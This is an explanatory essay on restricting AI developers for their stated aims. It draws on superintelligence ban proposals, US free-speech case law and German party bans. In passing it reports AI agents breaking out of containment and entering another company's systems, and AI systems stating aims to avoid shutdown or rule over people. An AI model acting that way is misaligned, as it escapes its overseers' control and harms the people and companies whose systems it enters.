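# Restricting AI developers and AI systems for their declared aims

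## What it means to restrict someone for a declared aim

A declared aim is a goal that someone has stated as their own, such as in a company's charter, a founder's speech or an AI system's output. Governments mostly restrict people for what they do, but some laws allow the state to act on what a person or group intends, before any harm has happened. Since 2025, campaigners and legislators have cited AI developers' declared aims as a reason to restrict those developers.

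The best-known case is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from powerful technologies, released on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The preamble says that many leading AI companies "have the stated goal of building superintelligence in the coming decade", meaning AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It then lists the concerns this goal has raised, from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to human extinction.

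The statement itself is one sentence, in which the signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" to last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. An early count was 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Future of Life Institute has since reported 134,015. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for work that underlies modern AI, as well as the conservative strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice.

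Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the statement, wrote that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". In the launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), he says it merely asks for sufficient precautions, given that the developers themselves see a substantial risk of the technology wiping out humanity. That fits the first condition, scientific agreement on safety, but not really the second, public support. If every scientist agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public still did not want it, the prohibition would remain. The release also reports a US poll by the institute in which 64% of respondents thought that nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the present unregulated development. The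 statement does not specify who would decide whether either condition had been met.

The preamble cites what the companies say they want to build, which is a declared aim. Russell cites developers' statements about how dangerous they think it is, which are declarations but not aims.

Restricting someone for a declared aim can also mean more than one thing. A legislature may treat a company's announced goal as a reason to pass a rule that binds everybody, or an official may restrict one company because of what it has said. One way to distinguish these is to ask whether the restriction would still apply if the company had kept quiet. The prohibition that the signatories want would, because it would also stop a firm that had never mentioned superintelligence from building it. But a political organisation that a government bans for its programme might have avoided the ban by keeping the programme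 to itself.

Most people who cite AI companies' aims do so in the first of these ways. The campaigner Connor Leahy told Canadian MPs, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that companies advertise superintelligence as their primary goal, and that this is "something the government can act on now". Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, complained to the news agency AFP that a few powerful companies are "very openly saying" that they want to build it, as quoted in TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*. Both took this openness as proof that the danger is not hypothetical, and neither was asking for measures against one named firm.

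### From belief to harm

There are several stages between wanting something and doing harm. In an arson, for example, a man comes to believe that his neighbour's house ought to burn (belief), tells people so (statement), buys petrol (preparation), and pours it under the neighbour's door and strikes a match (attempt). The house then burns (harm).

Ordinary criminal law does not punish beliefs. It usually does not punish statements either, although there are exceptions for threats, incitement (urging others to commit a crime) and conspiracy (agreeing with others to commit one). Most preparation, such as buying petrol, is also legal. Liability usually begins with an attempt. Under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, English courts ask whether the accused did something "more than merely preparatory" to the offence. Many US states require a "substantial step" towards it.

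Declared aims are often important evidence in the exceptional cases where the law punishes preparation. In England, for example, it is an offence to keep anything, including petrol, with the intention of using it to destroy another person's property. Only the owner's intention distinguishes this from keeping petrol for a lawnmower, and the simplest evidence of that intention is often what the owner told people. Since 2006, British terrorism law has also allowed a sentence of up to life imprisonment for anyone who intends to commit an act of terrorism and does anything to prepare for it. Declaring the aim is not itself the crime in such cases, but without that declaration a prosecutor may be unable to prove intention.

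For an AI developer, the belief might be that machines can and should surpass people. The developer states this belief in a charter or an interview, then prepares by acquiring money, chips, electricity and researchers. The attempt is a training run meant to produce such a system, and the harm is any damage that the system, or someone using it, then causes.

Criminal law is of little use against this sequence. A developer can be guilty of an attempt only if the thing attempted is a crime, and building superintelligence is not one until a legislature makes it so. The law of attempt also mostly requires intention, and most developers do not intend the harm that their critics fear. A company that hopes to build the system safely, while knowing that it may fail, is at worst reckless, meaning that it knowingly runs an unjustified risk. Recklessness generally becomes a crime only when something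 has gone wrong, or at least when somebody is in concrete danger. The preparation also looks like ordinary business, since a data centre that serves a chatbot today can train its successor next year.

Regulators routinely act earlier than prosecutors. A drug company needs permission before it sells a medicine, and a power company needs a licence before it runs a reactor, and nobody has to suspect either of bad intentions first. Some legislators now want the same for AI. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules, and federal approval before anyone deploys an advanced system. The Los Angeles Times reported that the bill "faces long odds" in Congress (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).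 In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose punishing attempts to get around the ban with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. That would create an offence that does not exist now, and prosecutors could then act as early as the training run.

An earlier bill, Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would intervene one stage sooner by stopping the construction of large AI data centres until Congress had passed laws on AI safety, jobs and energy costs. Its findings quote industry leaders' own predictions in support. On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in Britain to prohibit superintelligence. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, calls it the first of its kind in the world in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. Miotti has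 been circulating a draft of a similar law in Washington.

### What the aim is

Different declared aims can give different kinds of reason to worry. One way to sort them is by what would happen if the speaker achieved them exactly as stated.

Some aims are harmful because achieving them would itself be the harm. The clearest example in AI is the aim of replacing humanity with machines. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that people should prepare for a handover from humanity to AI and embrace it. Sutton would not accept that this aim is harmful, but most people, and presumably most courts, would say that an aim is harmful in itself if achieving it means the end of humans or of their control over the future.

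Far more often, the developer declares a lawful aim with dangerous side effects. The standard case is building superintelligence safely. If the developer succeeds on its own terms, the result is new medicines and cheap energy, and the danger comes from falling short. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, a Common Dreams article, reports a 2026 post in which Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving", warned that people could lose control of such systems, and urged the industry to depart from its "default path". Wang said he wanted the technology to give all humans more agency. That aim is not harmful, although the project might still end in disaster.

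The line between these two cases depends on whether anybody can build a superintelligence and keep it under control, a factual question that experts have not settled. The actor Stephen Fry, another signatory, said at the launch of the statement that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power beyond human understanding and control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that any superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone. If they are right, safe superintelligence is impossible, at least for now, and a developer who pursues it is pursuing the catastrophe, whatever it has in mind. Even so, the developer does not want the catastrophe, which makes a large difference in a criminal court.

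A government may also object to a lawful aim because it conflicts with policy. For example, a company may refuse to let armed forces use its models for certain purposes, as Anthropic did before its litigation with the US Department of War. Such an aim need not injure anyone, whether the company achieves it or not. These cases can be hard for outsiders to recognise, because an official who dislikes an aim has a strong incentive to describe it as a security threat.

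Vague wording makes the sorting harder. The preamble to the Statement describes superintelligence as outperforming all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban proposed by Sanders and Casar has a much lower threshold. It would cover any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A developer that announced a plan to match human experts in most fields would be declaring an aim that the bill forbids and the Statement does not mention. On 29 September 2026 six US companies signed a White House accord "on Super Intelligence", but the phrase there refers broadly to AI, as the Center for AI Safety notes in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Signing the accord is therefore not a declaration that a company means to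 build a superintelligence.

### Who is speaking

A company declares its aims through its charter, its contracts and the people it authorises to speak for it. The preamble to the Statement is about company aims, since it attributes the goal to "leading AI companies" and not to anyone who works for them.

Founders and employees also speak for themselves, and what they say can differ a good deal from the company's line. Several employees of AI firms endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who made clear that the endorsement did not come from the company. Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times, 2026) also quotes Coxon's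 claim that executives "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. If that is true, a regulator who reads only official documents will see less concern than executives express in private. Treating whatever staff post online as the company's position would give a confused picture, however, and a founder's remark at a party is weak evidence of what the company will do, though it is stronger if the founder controls the company.

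An AI system may also state aims, such as avoiding shutdown or having AI rule over people. It is unclear whether such statements report anything like an intention, because language models learn to write by predicting human text, which contains plenty of similar sentences. No AI system holds legal rights or answers to a court, so in practice any restriction falls on the company that makes or runs the system. The coalition that Tegmark helped to assemble in March 2026 wants lawmakers to rule out legal personhood for AI. Restrictions on an AI system can also be more drastic than a state's restrictions on a person's speech. A developer can retrain or delete a model, and under the Sanders–Casar bill a federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. AI systems also act without announcing it. Miotti describes OpenAI agents that broke out of containment in the summer of 2026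 and got into another company's systems, which is conduct regardless of what aim the agents would have stated.

### Imminence, proportionality and three views

Imminence, a legal idea that comes up in almost every dispute of this kind, is the requirement that harm be close at hand before the state may use force or impose a restriction. How close depends on the body of law. In US law on incitement, the harm must be moments or perhaps hours away, while some writers on national self-defence ask only whether this is the last good chance to act.

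Proportionality is a test of the measure rather than the danger. A measure is proportionate if it has a legitimate aim, can achieve that aim, is the mildest measure that would do so, and does not sacrifice more than it protects. A ban on all AI research would probably not be the mildest option if requiring a licence for the largest training runs would prevent the same harm.

People who accept both ideas still disagree about what a declared aim can justify, and they fall roughly into three camps. The first holds that a state may restrict only conduct. On this view people may hold and announce any aim, and officials have to wait for acts, although a preparatory act such as a training run may be enough. The second starts from militant democracy, the doctrine that a democracy may restrict those who aim to abolish it before they succeed. Several states can ban an organisation for its aims on this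 basis, and this camp argues that building software should not protect an organisation from a ban if its aims are hostile enough to humanity. The third would regulate a system for what it can do, whatever its developer says or intends. The Sanders–Casar definition of superintelligence takes this form, since it refers to what a system can do or could easily be modified to do, and not to what anybody wants from it.

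## The view that only conduct may be restricted

People who hold that a state may restrict only conduct usually start from the harm principle, which the philosopher John Stuart Mill set out in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that society may use power over its members against their will only to prevent harm to others. Opinions rarely do harm by themselves. In Mill's example, a newspaper should be free to print the claim that corn dealers starve the poor, but the state may punish someone who makes the same claim to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house.

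Mill thought officials may intervene before anyone is hurt if they see a person "evidently preparing to commit a crime". But he also thought governments abuse the power to prevent crime more easily than the power to punish it, because an official can describe almost any freedom as making crime easier.

### Reasons to wait for an act

Predictions that someone will cause harm are often wrong, especially when the harm is rare. Suppose that 100,000 people announce a violent aim and 100 of them will act on it. Officials use a method that correctly classifies 90% of those who will act and 90% of those who will not. It flags 90 people who will act and 9,990 who will not, so if officials restrict everyone flagged, more than 99% of the people they restrict are harmless. These figures are invented, but the result is similar for any rare harm unless the method is extremely accurate.

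A Supreme Court ruling in 1966 led to a rough, unplanned test of whether doctors could predict who was dangerous. After the ruling, New York moved nearly a thousand patients out of its hospitals for the criminally insane, where doctors had kept them because they judged them dangerous. The sociologists Henry Steadman and Joseph Cocozza found that over the next four years fewer than 3% behaved so violently that the state sent them back. Many of the patients were middle-aged or older by then, which probably lowered the rate.

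The argument is weaker for companies. A firm that announces a goal and then raises billions of dollars to reach it is much more likely to try than a man who makes threats in a pub. It is still uncertain whether the firm will succeed and whether its success would hurt anyone.

Somebody who has only spoken can also change their mind. Under the Model Penal Code, which many US states have drawn on for their criminal law, a person who completely and voluntarily gives up a crime has a defence even after beginning to attempt it. If the state restricts people as soon as they declare an aim, they have less reason to reconsider, because they are already being restricted for it.

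Such a rule also gives power to governments. In 1799 the British MP George Tierney opposed a law that banned several radical societies by name. He said of the ministers, "Those whom they cannot prove to be guilty, they will punish for their suspicion," and predicted that they would need a swarm of spies and informers. Justice Hugo Black quoted the speech in his concurring opinion in *Noto v. United States* (1961), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a member of the Communist Party. People who know that their aims can get them into trouble also stop declaring them. In AI, this would be a loss, since the preamble to the *Statement on Superintelligence* could cite the companies' goal only because they had been open about it.

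The criminal lawyers Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner give a modern version of this caution in *Preventive Justice* (2014). The University of Oxford's *Preventive Justice Project* uses the term for measures taken against people who have done no harm yet, "lest they should do harm". Ashworth and Zedner do not oppose such measures in principle. Carvalho (2015), in *Review of Preventive justice*, explains that they trace prevention back to the beginnings of the liberal state and catalogue its present forms, from detention before trial to civil orders against antisocial behaviour and measures against contagious disease. They argue that a state has a duty to protect people from harm and also a duty of justice to respect individual rights. They object that protection usually takes priority when the two conflict, so they want principled limits and independent review for every coercive preventive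 measure.

This is less absolute than a rule that only conduct counts. A person in quarantine has usually done nothing wrong and declared nothing. Carvalho also objects that Ashworth and Zedner take their limits from the law of punishment and assume that law is sound. On this view, the demand for security can rest on the same concern for individual liberty, because people who live in fear of attack are not very free. If Carvalho is right, an appeal to liberty does not settle how early a state may act.

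### From Schenck to Brandenburg

The First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge freedom of speech, so American judges have had to work out in detail where opinion ends and punishable conduct begins. They took fifty years to reach the present rule.

In the first major case, *Schenck v. United States* (1919), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Charles Schenck, a Socialist Party official in Philadelphia. During the First World War, Schenck and others had mailed 15,000 leaflets attacking conscription. The leaflet told readers not to "submit to intimidation", but it openly recommended only peaceful steps, such as a petition. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the question was whether the words created "a clear and present danger" of a harm that Congress may prevent, and conceded that in peacetime Schenck would have been within his rights. Although the test sounds strict, Holmes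 did not ask whether the leaflet had persuaded any conscripts.

Charlotte Anita Whitney helped found California's Communist Labor Party. According to Teaching American History's annotated edition of *Whitney v. California*, she voted at a convention against a platform that called for a workers' revolution. California still prosecuted her under a law against joining groups that advocate crime as a means of political change. The Supreme Court upheld her conviction, giving great weight to the legislature's judgment that such groups are dangerous.

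Justice Louis Brandeis's separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Whitney v. California* (1927) is still probably the best short defence of the conduct view by a judge. Brandeis objected that California was punishing "a step in preparation" which threatened public order only remotely, if at all. He argued that a state may suppress speech only if the danger is both serious and so imminent that it may arrive before there is an opportunity for full discussion. Where there is time to answer a bad argument, "the remedy to be applied is more speech, not enforced silence". Because the danger must also be serious, a state could not make it a felony to join a society which teaches that walkers have a moral right to cross unfenced wasteland, even if a trespass was about to happen. Brandeis nevertheless voted to uphold the conviction because there was evidence of a conspiracy at the time to commit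 serious crimes.

By contrast, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dennis v. United States* (1951) upheld the convictions of eleven Communist Party leaders under the Smith Act, a 1940 law against advocating the violent overthrow of the government. Prosecutors had charged them with agreeing to organise a party that would teach and advocate such an overthrow. As Justice Black pointed out in dissent, they were not charged with attempting one, or even with saying or writing anything designed to bring one about. In the lower court, Judge Learned Hand had asked how long a government that discovers such a conspiracy must wait before acting, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Dennis v. United States* recounts. He proposed weighing "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" against the invasion of free speech needed to avoid it.

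Chief Justice Fred Vinson adopted this formula in the leading opinion. Under it, the worse the feared outcome, the less likely it has to be, and imminence is no longer a separate requirement. Vinson wrote that a government need not wait until "the putsch is about to be executed". If the feared outcome is human extinction, even a tiny probability might be enough to justify silencing somebody.

Justice William O. Douglas, who also dissented, noted that the defendants had taught a doctrine found chiefly in four books: one by Marx and Engels, one by Lenin, one by Stalin and a history of the Soviet party. A library could lawfully stock all four, but teaching them became a crime if the teacher believed them, so guilt depended on "who the teacher is". Douglas would have readily punished lessons in sabotage, assassination or street warfare, but the trial record contained none. He called the American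 Communists "miserable merchants of unwanted ideas" who could not have carried a village in an election. He also quoted Thomas Jefferson's view that officials need not interfere until "principles break out into overt acts". The party's history also shows how unstable declared aims can be. Its leaders dissolved it during the war and replaced it with an association that favoured cooperation between workers and employers, then turned it back into a revolutionary party in 1945.

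Six years later, the U.S. Supreme Court limited prosecutions under the Smith Act in *Yates v. United States*. The trial judge had told jurors, in effect, that advocating forcible overthrow was a crime if the speaker intended to bring it about, whether or not the words would stir anyone to act. Justice John Marshall Harlan rejected this test and held that the speaker must urge listeners to do something, now or later, not just believe something. He found hundreds of passages of doctrinal argument in the record and very few calls to action. The Court ordered the acquittal of five defendants and allowed a retrial of the other nine. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry *Yates v. United States*, the ruling virtually ended prosecutions of American Communists.

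In *Scales v. United States* (1961), one of two cases on Communist Party membership decided the same day, a bare majority of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Junius Scales, a senior party official. It did so only because the jury had found that he was an active member, knew of the party's illegal advocacy and personally intended to overthrow the government by violence. Justice Harlan wrote that guilt is personal and that a member who joined for the party's lawful aims commits no crime. Scales received a six-year sentence and served 15 months before President Kennedy commuted it, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Scales v. United States*.

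The evidence against John Noto, who ran the party's work around Buffalo, was weaker, and he won. Noto had said of a local reporter that the time would come to put such people against a wall and shoot them, which the justices took as spite. They gave more weight to the party's plan to place members in steel mills and car factories, which might one day have made sabotage easier, but they found no proof that the party was then advocating violence.

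Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader in Ohio, invited a television reporter to film a rally on a farm. The film showed twelve hooded figures, some with guns, burning a cross, and Brandenburg warning that there might have to be "some revengeance" if the government went on suppressing white people. An Ohio court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), overruled *Whitney* and announced the test that still applies. A state may not punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking unless the advocacy is directed to "inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to have that effect.

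The justices did not overrule *Dennis*, in which Vinson had refused to make imminence a condition for punishment, and they listed it among the cases that had discredited *Whitney*. They also repeated from *Noto* that teaching the necessity of violence differs from "preparing a group for violent action". This suggests that organised preparation remains punishable even when nobody has set a date for the violence.

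### What the state may still do

This leaves the ordinary law of preparation in place. To convict people of conspiracy under the general federal statute, prosecutors must prove both an agreement and an overt act, meaning some step towards the crime by one of the conspirators. The step can be lawful in itself, such as renting a van. The Smith Act, by contrast, required no overt act, and Justice Robert Jackson pointed out in *Dennis* that in antitrust cases the agreement alone is the offence. An overt act does not turn advocacy into something else. If people agree to preach a doctrine and then hire a hall, hiring the hall is an act, but it only serves the preaching. The justices made much the same point in *Yates*, where the lower court had treated proof of an overt act as a substitute for proof that the defendants had called for action.

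The law of attempt is stricter. Many states require a substantial step toward the crime, and under the Model Penal Code that step must strongly confirm the criminal purpose. Lying in wait for the victim or scouting the planned scene of the crime would do so.

Prosecutors may also use what people say to prove what they intended. In *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993), Todd Mitchell had asked friends whether they felt "hyped up to move on some white people", then pointed out a white boy, whom the group beat unconscious. The state could already punish Mitchell for the battery, and he received a longer sentence because he had chosen the victim by race. His own words were part of the evidence. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the sentence, holding that the First Amendment does not stop prosecutors from using speech to prove the elements of a crime or a motive.

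*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) is harder to reconcile with this view. US law makes it a crime to give material support to groups the government has designated as foreign terrorist organisations. The Humanitarian Law Project wanted to teach conflict resolution to two of them, the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka and the Kurdistan Workers' Party (Mark and Scher 2025, *Governing AI R&D*). The Supreme Court allowed the government to forbid this, reasoning in part that any help frees up resources for violence. It did not require proof that either group was about to attack the United States.

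Teaching people to settle disputes peacefully is speech, and nobody thought the teachers wanted violence. A strict defender of the conduct view therefore has to say either that the case was wrongly decided or that working with a violent group is conduct, even when the work consists of talking. The second answer has some support in the ruling, which left people free to praise the same groups independently. The justices also said they were not suggesting that Congress could impose the same prohibition on support for domestic organisations.

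### Announcements, training runs and weights

On the conduct view, a company's announcement that it plans to build superintelligence is only speech. It is further from punishable incitement under *Brandenburg* than the Klan speech was, because building superintelligence is currently legal. A training run is conduct, since it uses chips and electricity and would be the same act if the developer had kept quiet about its purpose.

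Somebody who holds this view can therefore support very strong laws. The ban that Sanders and Casar propose would apply to what developers build, as would a licence for large training runs. But the view rules out targeting one company because its founder called superintelligence the goal. A company targeted this way might also sue for retaliation against protected speech, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Department of War.

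Software complicates the distinction because programmers write it in languages that people can read. Mark and Scher examine how far US courts would let a government restrict AI research and the release of models. Their main precedent is a 1990s case about Daniel Bernstein, who needed a government licence to publish an encryption program, Snuffle. The lower court treated the program as speech, while the appeal judges distinguished source code, which people read, from object code, which only instructs a machine. The ruling does not bind other courts. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, since engineers write and discuss them, but probably does not protect the weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training produces.

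That seems right for a company that sells access to a model and keeps the weights on its own servers. It is less clear for a developer that publishes weights partly so that other researchers can study how the model works, because the same file is then both a tool and a subject of research. Courts have often avoided deciding whether a given program is speech and have upheld restrictions aimed at what the program does.

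Mark and Scher are fairly optimistic about licences. If a court decided that AI development or output was speech, a requirement to get approval before release would be a prior restraint, meaning a restriction on speech before it occurs. Courts accept such licensing schemes if they set clear standards, require prompt decisions, provide access to judges and make the government justify refusals.

The legal standard then depends on whether the safety tests are neutral about content. A neutral rule must serve an important public interest, whereas a rule aimed at particular content must serve a compelling one and be narrowly drawn. Mark and Scher argue that tests for scheming or power-seeking examine a model's conduct. They admit that conduct is hard to separate from content here, because a language model's output is almost entirely text, which a person reads or a computer turns into an action.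 A test for bioweapon instructions would probably count as a restriction on content, although they think the interest in preventing such weapons could justify it.

Making AI research secret is much riskier in court. The government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", the standard the Supreme Court applied in 1971 when it let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The closest precedent in the government's favour dates from 1979, when a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing what it called the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on it. The hydrogen bomb's destructive power was well known, but Mark and Scher, writing in September 2025, saw no comparable demonstration for AI.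 OpenAI's agents have since got into another company's systems. The government could cite that incident in court, but it falls far short of irreparable damage to a nation.

Their paper is a first attempt at a large question. Mark did most of the work as a fellow of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which presents the analysis as a starting point for others.

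### Harm that cannot be undone

The main objection to the conduct view is that it may fail when the first harmful act leaves no chance to respond. Mark and Scher observe that governments have usually reacted to disasters. The US created the Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and Congress reformed banking after the financial crisis. Society survived those disasters and could learn from them, but it might not survive losing control of a superintelligence.

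Vinson made a version of this argument in *Dennis* when he refused to make the government "wait until the catalyst is added". The Court used it against a party with no prospect of taking power, which should make people a little wary of it. But the comparison is not entirely fair to those who worry about AI, because the leading developers have the money and engineers that the American Communists lacked, and their systems improve every few months.

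Defenders of the conduct view can reply that the law can restrict conduct before it causes harm. Even Douglas, who wanted to protect the Communists' teaching, denied that a nation must wait to act until it is too weak to protect itself. A legislature that fears an irreversible outcome can require a licence for an early act, such as starting a training run above a certain size. It can do so partly because of what developers have said, as long as the law applies equally to developers who have said nothing. A company's declared aims could then help to show that it broke the law on purpose.

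The reply works only if building a dangerous system involves a recognisable act that a government can stop in time. At present it probably does, because frontier models need huge numbers of chips in buildings that are difficult to hide. A developer might still train in secret or split a run into parts that fall below the threshold, but those are problems of enforcement, and a rule based on declared aims would not catch a secretive developer either. A more serious problem would arise if better algorithms eventually let a small team build a dangerous system on ordinary hardware. The last step a government could easily stop might then be the publication of the algorithm, which is the part of AI development that the First Amendment is most likely to protect.

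## The view that an organisation may be banned for its aims

A party that plans to abolish elections may break no law before it wins one. It can recruit, campaign and raise money as its rivals do, and once in government it can rewrite the laws and replace the judges who might have stopped it. If officials wait for a harmful act, that act may also remove their power to respond. Supporters of militant democracy conclude that a democracy may ban such a party for its aims while it is still in opposition.

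### The case for acting early

The Nazis were unusually frank about their plans. In 1928 Joseph Goebbels wrote that they were entering parliament to arm themselves with democracy's weapons. Two years later Hitler told a court that the party would take power legally and that heads would then roll.

The phrase "militant democracy" comes from two articles published in 1937 by Karl Loewenstein, a German constitutional lawyer who had moved to the United States after the Nazis drove him from his post in Munich. Loewenstein thought fascism was mainly a technique for winning power, with very little doctrine to refute. The technique depended on democratic freedoms: a free press to slander opponents, the right of assembly to march, and seats in parliament to paralyse it. In his view, democrats who insisted on granting these freedoms equally to everyone were helping their enemies. He called this attitude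 "exaggerated formalism of the rule of law", a phrase quoted in *Political party bans* (Baraník, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament. His remedies included limits on speech, assembly and association, and even the loss of citizenship. He paid much less attention to what would stop a government from using such powers against ordinary opponents.

The philosopher Karl Popper made a similar argument in a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). If a society tolerates even those set on destroying tolerance, he wrote, they will destroy it and the tolerant people along with it. Popper thought it would be very unwise to suppress extremists as long as argument and public opinion could keep them in check, though readers often take this "paradox of tolerance" as a licence to silence them. He claimed the right to use force against people who refuse to argue and teach their followers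 to answer arguments with fists or pistols.

John Rawls set a narrower rule in section 35 of *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He thought that members of an intolerant sect have no right to complain if others are intolerant of them, since people can complain only about breaches of principles they accept themselves. Even so, the tolerant may suppress the sect only when they sincerely and reasonably believe that their own security, or that of free institutions, is in danger. Rawls expected people who live under a just constitution to grow attached to it over time, so a small intolerant group would probably soften. He accepted that this might not happen if a group starts out very strong or grows too fast, and conceded that philosophy alone could not resolve what to do in that case.

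The Dutch jurist George van den Bergh offered a different justification in a 1936 lecture. He argued that democracy's great merit is that voters can correct their mistakes. They can reverse a bad tax at the next election, but they cannot vote to reverse the abolition of elections. Banning a party that aims to abolish elections therefore protects the choices of future voters. The argument requires people to agree only on the value of being able to change their minds, and it gives no reason to ban a party that is merely repugnant.

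Not all democrats accepted this view. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen held that a democracy must tolerate even its enemies, and that people who defend it by undemocratic means have already given it up. Few states follow Kelsen now, according to Hogan's *Analyzing The Risk Thresholds For Banning Political Parties After NPD II* (2022), which counts nineteen European states that have banned parties since 1945.

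### Article 21 and the German test

Article 21 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution of 1949, gives political parties special protection but withdraws it from some of them. A party is unconstitutional if its aims or its supporters' behaviour show that it seeks to weaken or destroy the "free democratic basic order" or to endanger the country's existence. The basic order covers human dignity, democracy and the rule of law, but not everything in the constitution, so a party may campaign to restore the monarchy or abolish the federal states.

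Only the federal government and the two chambers of parliament, the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, can apply for a ban on a national party. Only the Federal Constitutional Court can impose one, and two-thirds of the judges must agree. Until the court imposes a ban, no official may act against the party's existence. Ordinary associations have no such protection, and an interior minister can ban them.

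The judges first used this power in 1952, against the Socialist Reich Party. Former Nazis had founded the party, and it had won 11% of the vote in Lower Saxony a year earlier. As Hogan explains, the judges relied mainly on its resemblance to the Nazi Party, so they said little about what the state would have to prove against a party without Nazi origins.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court banned the Communist Party of Germany (KPD) in 1956. It held that a party could be banned without having used violence or committed any other crime. Merely advocating the overthrow of the government was not enough, but a party became unconstitutional once it had turned its anti-democratic ideas into a political programme that it firmly intended to carry out. Its chances of success did not matter. The KPD had won 2.2% of the vote in the 1953 federal election and no longer had any seats in the Bundestag.

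The judges gave up this last rule in a case about the National Democratic Party (NPD), a far-right party founded in 1964. A first attempt to ban it had collapsed in 2003. *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order* (Theil, 2017) attributes the collapse mainly to the domestic intelligence agencies' informants among the party's leaders. If state agents help to run a party, a court cannot easily tell whose aims it is examining. The Bundesrat applied again in 2013, after assurances that the informants had stopped work.

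In its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017), the Bundesverfassungsgericht unanimously refused to ban the NPD, although it found the party's aims incompatible with human dignity and democracy. The NPD wanted an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined "people's community", in which nobody of African or Asian descent could ever become German. The court also found that the party was working systematically towards this state.

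The judges based this on the word "seek" in Article 21. They held that a party seeks to abolish the democratic order only if it prepares to do so by planned action and there are specific and weighty indications that success is at least possible. The second condition, called potentiality, requires much less than a present danger, because the judges regarded a ban as a way to stop such dangers from arising. To assess it, a court looks at the party's membership, money, organisation, election results, public offices, allies and methods.

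The NPD did badly on nearly all of these. Its membership had fallen from 28,000 in 1969 to fewer than 6,000. It had won 1.3% of the vote in the last federal election, and held no seats in state parliaments and about 350 of more than 200,000 seats on local councils. More than 1,500 people had joined each of three marches against a home for asylum seekers in the Saxon town of Schneeberg, but only about 250 came to the fourth, when the NPD was more open about organising it. Right-wing extremists dominated Jamel, a tiny village in the north-east, but the judges treated it as an isolated case.

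Evidence of violence could have led to a ban. The judges said that a party which uses force, or creates an atmosphere of fear that keeps others out of politics, will usually meet the test even if it is small. The Bundesrat listed 57 convictions of NPD officials, but they covered 25 years, and many were minor or had no political background. It also pointed to more than a thousand offences against asylum seekers' homes in 2015, but the judges would not attribute these to the party merely because it had helped to create a hostile climate.

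The judges insisted that Article 21 prohibits organisations and not opinions. It requires planned action, but that action can consist entirely of lawful campaigning, which defenders of the conduct view would protect. The judges also declined to apply a separate proportionality test, because Article 21 leaves a court no choice once a party meets its conditions. In practice the potentiality requirement partly serves the same purpose, by sparing parties too weak to need banning.

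The ruling moved German law from a position like Loewenstein's to one much closer to Rawls's. It also left the state with only ordinary police and criminal law to use against a hostile but weak party. Within months, parliament amended the Basic Law so that the court could cut off a party's public funding for its aims alone, whatever its prospects of achieving them. In January 2024 the court cut off funding to the NPD, by then called Die Heimat, for six years.

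### Three cases in Strasbourg

European states that ban parties must also satisfy the European Court of Human Rights. Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of association, and a state may restrict that freedom only if the restriction is set out in law, serves one of the purposes the article lists, and is "necessary in a democratic society". Three rulings show how far the court lets a state rely on a party's aims.

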